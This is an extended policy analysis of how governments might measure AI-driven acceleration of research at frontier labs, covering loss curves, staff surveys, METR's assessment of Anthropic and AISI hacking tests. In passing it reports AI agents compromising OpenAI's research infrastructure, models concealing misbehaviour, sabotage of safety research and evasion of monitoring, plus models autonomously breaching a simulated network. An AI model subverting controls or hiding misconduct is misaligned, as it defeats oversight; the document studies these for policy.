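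*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A model that always gave the correct token a 37% chance would have a loss of 0.99. At 47% the loss would be 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He may be right, but nobody can yet calculate a model's abilities from its loss. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

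Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same set of code, which OpenAI took from its codebase and kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's newest internal model, so the result does not depend on a system that nobody outside the company has used.

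A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. AI improved rapidly in those years, but the progress came from training after the pretraining stage and from models that reason step by step before they answer. So the slow period in METR's comparison was slow only by this measure. The early rate was also so close to zero that small errors in it change the ratio a great deal. If the loss had really fallen by 0.04 a year in that period, the later rate would be about four times as fast instead of seven.

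The record leaves open several explanations for the recent fall:

- OpenAI may have used far more computing power. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the amount of computation that went into each model. If loss fell faster even for a given amount of computation, better methods would be responsible.
- The models may have trained on more code. The test consists of code, so this could lower the loss without making the models better at much else. Losses on other kinds of text would show whether it had.
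- The measurement itself may have changed. OpenAI switched to a different way of dividing text into tokens after GPT-4, and the published record may not correct for it. If a model gives two successive tokens a 50% chance each, its loss is 0.69. If a new system merges them into one token, the chance is 25% and the loss is 1.39, although the model predicts the text exactly as well as before. Measuring loss per character avoids this.
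- The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible.

None of these explanations requires AI to have done the research, though AI could have found the better methods. The record makes it quite likely that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but it provides almost no evidence about how much of the improvement came from AI.

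Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. His first objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese website, gives the examples he used. They compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability, on which higher is better:

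| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

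Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift the loss figure by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is an argument against regulating loss, and an adviser can accept it and still use loss as evidence. Kaplan is not a neutral judge, because his company would have to obey any such limit. Pachocki had proposed limits that combined loss with other measurements, so the two men disagree less than it may seem. Anthropic now intends to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also intends to share data with OpenAI.

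Evidence from outside the two companies supports Kaplan's main point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So someone who tracked only the loss would miss roughly half of the recent progress in these models. Ivanov does not know whether the same is true of the leading companies' private models.

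Companies measure loss on their own code, so governments can compare the trends at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a loss of 0.8 at one with a loss of 0.8 at the other. A shared, secret test text would allow a direct comparison, and a government laboratory could hold it.

### Why staff are poor judges of their own productivity

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much AI increased their output. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic limited the question to the kinds of project that people would have worked on anyway, but still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

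Even honest answers to such a question may be too high, because people have to compare their work with how it would have gone without AI. After a year or more of using AI every day, few can remember how long a task would take without it. They notice when an agent writes a program in an hour, but may forget the afternoon they spent finding out why it failed. Anthropic's staff also work among people who believe in the technology, and many presumably own shares in the company.

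METR's 2025 randomised trial is the best-known reason for caution. Experienced open-source software developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. AI slowed them down, but they believed it had made them faster.

That result no longer describes current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up study with newer models and concludes that they probably speed developers up materially. METR also ran the 2025 trial, so citing that trial to show that AI coding tools don't work means ignoring METR's own later conclusion. The trial is still relevant to surveys, because it showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping or hindering them.

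The follow-up also showed why this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, the trial will find that AI has no effect. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

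Timing individual tasks has also become a problem, because many developers now run several agents at once. Someone who used to finish a task in an hour and a half might now start three together and finish them all in two hours. Each task takes half an hour longer, but the developer has done four and a half hours' work in two.

A company could avoid both difficulties by randomizing teams instead of tasks. For two months, half the teams would use the newest internal model and the rest would keep the previous one. Reviewers who did not know which team had which model would then grade the results. Teams would have less reason to refuse because they would still have AI, and measuring each team's total output would account for agents working in parallel. The comparison would show how much one new model adds, which is more relevant to acceleration than the total benefit of AI. However, half the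 researchers would have to wait for a better tool. METR is exploring an alternative that requires nobody to give up AI, the automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

### What companies could report

In March 2026 a group led by researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a list of measurements that would give a fuller picture (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). The measurements cover how far AI has taken over research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. The group argues that no single measure tracks any of these perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a company may have good reason to use AI for more high-stakes decisions, but if people also find more defects in the AI's research, the combination is a warning.

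Anthropic and OpenAI have since published something close to several of the proposed measures:

| Proposed measure | Closest published figure |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Anthropic's repeated test of speeding up training code |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic's poll, and researchers' views in OpenAI's November report |
| How researchers spend their time | A section of OpenAI's November report |
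| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning |
| Reviews of past failures of oversight | Anthropic's estimate that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website |
| Incidents of AI subverting controls | OpenAI's account of agents that compromised its research infrastructure in July, though not a regular count |
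| Distribution of computing power | Anthropic's measure of allocation |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour | OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labour costs |

Many of these are partial matches. OpenAI's figure on planning, for instance, counts words rather than decisions. The two companies also choose their own definitions, and OpenAI's "researcher" includes managers and people who maintain the computer systems. OpenAI has begun to use Epoch AI's list of research activities. If both companies used the same list, a government could at least tell whether they were describing the same kind of work.

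Chan and colleagues consider the number of researchers one of the easier figures to collect, and outsiders can estimate it from public sources. It is hard to interpret because a company that has automated much of its research might need fewer people, or might hire more because each can now direct a team of agents. The number would be more useful alongside the split of spending between people and computing. If computing takes a growing share of the budget while the staff stays the same size and results arrive faster, AI is probably doing more of the research.

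Chan and colleagues also want companies to report safety research separately from work on making models more capable. An average productivity gain could hide from governments that AI speeds up one much more than the other. A threefold average, for example, could combine a fourfold gain for capability teams with a twofold gain for safety teams. Safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, and because a model that conceals its misbehaviour can make a safety method look more successful than it is.

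Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and perhaps publish only industry totals, for the distribution of computing, the division of spending, AI's part in high-stakes decisions and incidents of subversion. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a single company that had pulled far ahead of the others, so officials would need to see each company's figures even if the public did not.

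## Outside assessors working inside the companies

Even with confidential reporting, a government would depend on figures the company compiled itself. An assessor working inside the company can look at the records behind those figures and question the people who produced them. The fullest attempt at this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published report, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

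### What METR saw and who paid

METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and they held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

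METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this one of the most useful details in the assessment because it puts models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. A government that watches only product launches would date some advances too late and miss others.

METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could draw conclusions from Anthropic's scores, but it could not rerun the tests or see how the models handled work that no benchmark covers. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic's account of the division remains unverified.

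Anthropic invited METR to carry out the assessment, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. A briefing should therefore describe the assessment as done at Anthropic's invitation and funded by METR's donors.

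### From benchmark scores to a speed-up factor

METR's main measurement relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any such index has to deal with gaps in the data, because nobody has run every model on every test, and tests that were hard in 2024 may be trivial now. The solution, described in a set of technical notes called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* (2026), is item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one scale. In its simplest form,

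probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals a test's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that have never taken the same test through other models that have taken both tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of its tests overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so its scores cannot be compared directly with public ones.

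To get a speed-up factor, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits one straight line to those before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 1 point a month up to October 2025 and by 1.9 points a month afterwards, the factor would be 1.9, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic. At that pace, the company would make almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

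The 95% interval around this estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It accounts for chance variation in the scores but not for flaws in the method. When METR tried other reasonable analyses, the results ranged from 1.1, hardly a speed-up, to 2.9, nearly a tripling.

The estimate depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. Access therefore gave METR evidence, unavailable to outsiders, of a faster pace.

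But the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case their scores are a poorer guide to ability. An adviser who finds the first reason more convincing should use a number closer to 1.4, and one who prefers the second can stay near 1.9.

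The factor also depends on the baseline period. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, and it warns that progress in that period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the factor. Progress across the industry was fast by earlier standards, though Anthropic's may still have been slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. A writer who compared today's pace with that of 2022 to 2024 could therefore report a factor of around three from much the same evidence, so a minister should always hear which period the comparison uses.

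A higher score on the index is also not the same as more research. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another AI model can grade. Making code run faster is such a task, because anyone can time it and check that it still works. Researchers also routinely face much messier tasks, such as deciding whether an experiment disappointed because the idea was wrong or because the code had a bug. Developers find it easier to train models on tasks that a computer can mark, so scores on those tasks may rise faster than the models' ability to do research.

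The benchmarks are becoming less useful. Once several models score close to 100% on a test, their scores hardly distinguish them, and the index has to rely on the few tests that remain difficult. METR's estimate for next year will be less reliable than this one unless Anthropic adds harder tests.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR says it can confidently rule out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the speed-up. Compute that triples every year can produce steady progress, but it can produce a speed-up only if it starts growing faster, and METR found that it had not.

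Its positive conclusion is much less certain. METR guesses that AI caused a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, and thinks that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Caution is warranted because the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024 was about as large and came before coding agents did much of anyone's research. That earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, so a new method can evidently almost double the pace of progress without AI doing the research.

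Saying that "AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic" overstates METR's finding. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If progress is actually 1.4 times as fast as before, the same 80% share means AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.3.

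METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back progress. This last finding matters most for an intelligence explosion, because by Ho and Whitfill's estimates the acceleration fades if chips are the limit. It is also among the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the details.

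### What Anthropic withheld

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

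Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. That may be true, but Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers cannot tell whether it withheld any.

METR's earlier work shows that this much secrecy is avoidable. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence about the speed of research is probably harder to publish because much of it describes how to do the research faster.

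METR found the redacted evidence more informative than the public evidence, so Mowshowitz may be right to read the redactions as a sign that the hidden case is stronger. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. An adviser should treat the conclusion as the judgement of a well-informed group, and should not assume that the redacted passages contain proof.

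METR's judgement deserves a good deal of weight, partly because it went against what the group had expected. METR staff member Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. The more lasting problem is that METR, though it does not need Anthropic's money, needs its permission to come back. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

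### The February and August risk reports

METR has also reviewed what Anthropic writes about automated research. It agreed with the conclusion of the February risk report, even though it found that the report did not support that conclusion. METR thought the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

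Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of its staff. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that the argument concentrated on full automation and overlooked the danger that research could speed up a lot before full automation arrived. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

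By August the disagreement had moved to the size of the speed-up. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a factor of 2. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic also put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

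The public sentence may well have been true. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was comparing its research with the same research done without AI, and METR's November figures suggest a factor of about 1.7 for that comparison. But the public version left out the uncertainty. A reader would have concluded that Anthropic had ruled out a factor of 2, when the company thought it plausible.

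That doubt mattered because of Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani quote it.

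So a company can understate its progress as well as exaggerate it, even while preparing to sell shares to investors who would welcome a higher number. Anthropic may have chosen its wording to stay below a threshold, or out of ordinary caution about an uncertain estimate. An official who automatically discounted everything Anthropic said about its own progress would have moved further from METR's view in August. Asking the company for its central estimate, its range, and the probability it gave to a factor above 2 would have been more useful. With those figures, the government could have decided for itself whether 1.97 was close enough to 2 to matter.

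Both reviews also arrived late. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, and its review of the August report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If progress has doubled in speed, 16 weeks now bring as much change as 32 weeks used to. A government that waits for the published review will probably be reading about models the company has already replaced.

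### What would make outside assessments stronger

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information should verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels" of thoroughness, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors.

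METR had unusually deep access, but its work was far from the highest level. It had eleven weeks, it used records that Anthropic provided, and Anthropic could decline its requests. There is no sign that Anthropic falsified anything. Still, the assessment is better evidence of what Anthropic's records show than of whether those records are complete.

The terms for publishing have improved. On 20 October METR released a review, written under the older terms, of another part of the August report, on misaligned AI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto can mislead the public even if every assessor is honest. If a company receives ten reviews and blocks the three critical ones,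 readers will see seven favourable reviews and no sign of disagreement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team's six members use company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. The November assessment shows that a company that cannot block a report can still remove most of the evidence from it.

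A government could ask that someone other than the company decide what to redact. An official with a security clearance, for example, could read both versions and remove only what would help a competitor or an attacker. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year. Publishing the evidence then would at least show whether the assessors had judged it well. For urgent decisions, the government needs the full version at once. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get it.

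Assessors should also have more control over what they see. They could start from a complete index of the company's internal measurements, choose the items they want, and select interviewees at random from the staff list. The company could still refuse a request, but the assessors would publish a list of refusals. Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, and readers of METR's report can learn this only because METR chose to mention it and Anthropic allowed it to stay in the report.

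A second team would help most with matters of judgement. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and another group might have made other choices. The two teams should receive the same data and write down their conclusions before they talk to each other. If one arrived at 1.3 and the other at 2.5, the minister would know that the evidence was not yet conclusive. Agreement at about 2 would be much more useful than a second commentary on METR's report. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These are candidates for the second team, though some may lack the skills to measure the speed of AI research.

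More teams also mean more places where secrets can leak. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably ask a second team to meet strict security standards before giving it any access.

Money is less of a problem for METR than it would be for most assessors. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A commercial firm that hoped to sell other services to Anthropic would struggle to meet that standard, however careful its staff were. One remedy would be for all frontier developers to pay into a fund, which a public body would use to pay assessors it chose itself. No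 assessor would then lose income by displeasing the company it was examining. Governments should also check for their own influence, since METR receives some money from the AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

Better terms will not help much if nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether humans might lose control of AI, and companies seldom make claims in a form that anyone could verify. She wants the evidence published so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

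Her argument also applies to speed-up factors, because there is no standard rule for which models to include or which baseline to use. Brundage and colleagues are right that some details have to stay confidential, but the choice of method rarely does. Assessors could publish their method before they see the data, and run it on public models so that others can repeat the calculation. This would protect the company's secrets, and critics would have less reason to suspect that the assessors had chosen a method to get the answer they wanted.

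## Tests run by governments and independent researchers

A government can also find out what a model can do by giving it tasks. Testers choose the tasks, decide how much time and computing power to allow, and can set the same tasks for models from rival companies. The results therefore depend much less on what a developer chooses to disclose. But these tests don't measure whether using the model has sped up a company's research.

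Governments can test some models without anyone's permission, by buying access to commercial models or downloading open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the leading closed models had been four to seven months earlier. A country with no agreements with developers can therefore learn roughly what the best products could do half a year ago. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap may widen again.

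### The British and American institutes

AISI opened in November 2023 as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), ministers called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. AISI's access to unreleased models depends on developers' goodwill, so, like METR, it needs them to keep inviting it back.

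AISI often gets access to models before the public does. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and in November 2026 it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But companies use models internally before releasing them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on GPT-6 Astra, which it was still preparing to release in September. Nothing AISI has published suggests that companies wait for its results before using a model internally, and internal use matters most for automated AI research.

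The American body, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary cooperation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader.

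It has also stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. AISI did publish a joint assessment in July, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In August the White House settled the details of voluntary hacking tests for American models, but an official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still secret a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

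Some of the centre's officials now report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. For an adviser in another country, the secrecy matters more than the reporting line, because the American tests may have produced findings that were not made public.

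AISI used to share its results mainly with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. A year later AISI's website was still directing readers to it, although parts of it were out of date. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. That change raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Models released that spring exceeded even the faster trend. A minister who wants current figures should ask the institute instead of relying on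 an annual report.

AISI has published much less on automated AI research. In April 2026 it updated its method for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in October it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Neither measures how much research a model can do on its own. The institute contributed most directly through a university-led study, described below, that several of its staff co-wrote.

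### A warning about hacking that a government checked

The best example so far of a government testing a developer's warning about its own model involves hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its next model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, one level above its rating for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the policy, as OpenAI set it out in September, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only the goal.

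Because the definition was public, outsiders could test the model against it. The security research firm Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI published a more alarming result on 1 December.

AISI tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into and take over. In April 2026 it used a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025.

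AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Range | Complete successes | Median time | Median cost |
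|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results do not reflect what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during 15 hours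 of activity and cut off its access. Some of GPT-6 Astra's runs also did not finish, and these count as failures if the model ran out of time, but not if a technical fault stopped them.

Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. The model attacked the same network in every run, so the results give little idea of how it would do against a different one.

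AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition for that rating well, since the models planned and carried out whole attacks on a well-protected target. They are weaker evidence for the first, because one simulated network cannot represent "many" real systems, but a model needs to meet only one condition. AISI and Irregular may also disagree less than it seems, because they could mean different things by "hardened". An adviser should check which defences each tester included.

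AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model within about a week, and the test results came out roughly a fortnight after that. The NCSC responded to the results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a notice addressed to all organisations. AISI could check the model this quickly because it had started building the range months before it needed it.

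### What the hacking results imply for research

OpenAI described its model's hacking ability accurately even though it could have gained from exaggerating it. That is a reason to take its next statement about an existing model somewhat more seriously. It is much weaker support for the promise of an automated researcher by March 2028, because that is a forecast about a system that does not exist yet.

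AISI did see behaviour on Zero Energy that resembles research. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which the institute had seen on its ranges before. But an attacker, unlike many researchers, knows at once whether an attempt has worked. So the results show that AI can now do long, inventive technical work when it gets clear feedback, but they don't show how well it does without that feedback.

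The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is also not evidence that AI caused the improvement, because more computing power or better training by human researchers would explain it equally well.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in a few minutes.

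METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a horizon of ten hours and, for simplicity, a *k* of 1. The model then completes 91% of one-hour tasks, 80% of tasks lasting two and a half hours, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. Someone who needs work to be right four times out of five would consider this a model for two-and-a-half-hour tasks. Whether 50% is good enough depends on how easy it is to spot a failure and how much harm one does.

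METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update that METR released in early 2026, puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. If that pace continued through 2027, models in early 2028 would have a horizon of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, which implies a horizon of around ten hours in early 2026. According to the analysis, though, growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly.

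A six-month horizon in early 2028 would offer only limited support for OpenAI's target, which falls at almost the same time. The tasks are coding tasks, on which developers work especially hard to improve AI's performance, and AI can pass a test without doing the job well. In March 2026 METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark.

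The measure also has a ceiling. Suppose the test contains only five eight-hour tasks. On the curve above, a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete an average of 2.8 of them, and a model with a 40-hour horizon 4.2. Luck on one or two tasks could therefore quadruple the estimated horizon. Readers of the analysis noticed a possible case of this when METR published its figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon had jumped, but the 80% horizon, which depends on shorter tasks, was still close to its earlier trend. One reader pointed out that some METR staff also suspected noise.

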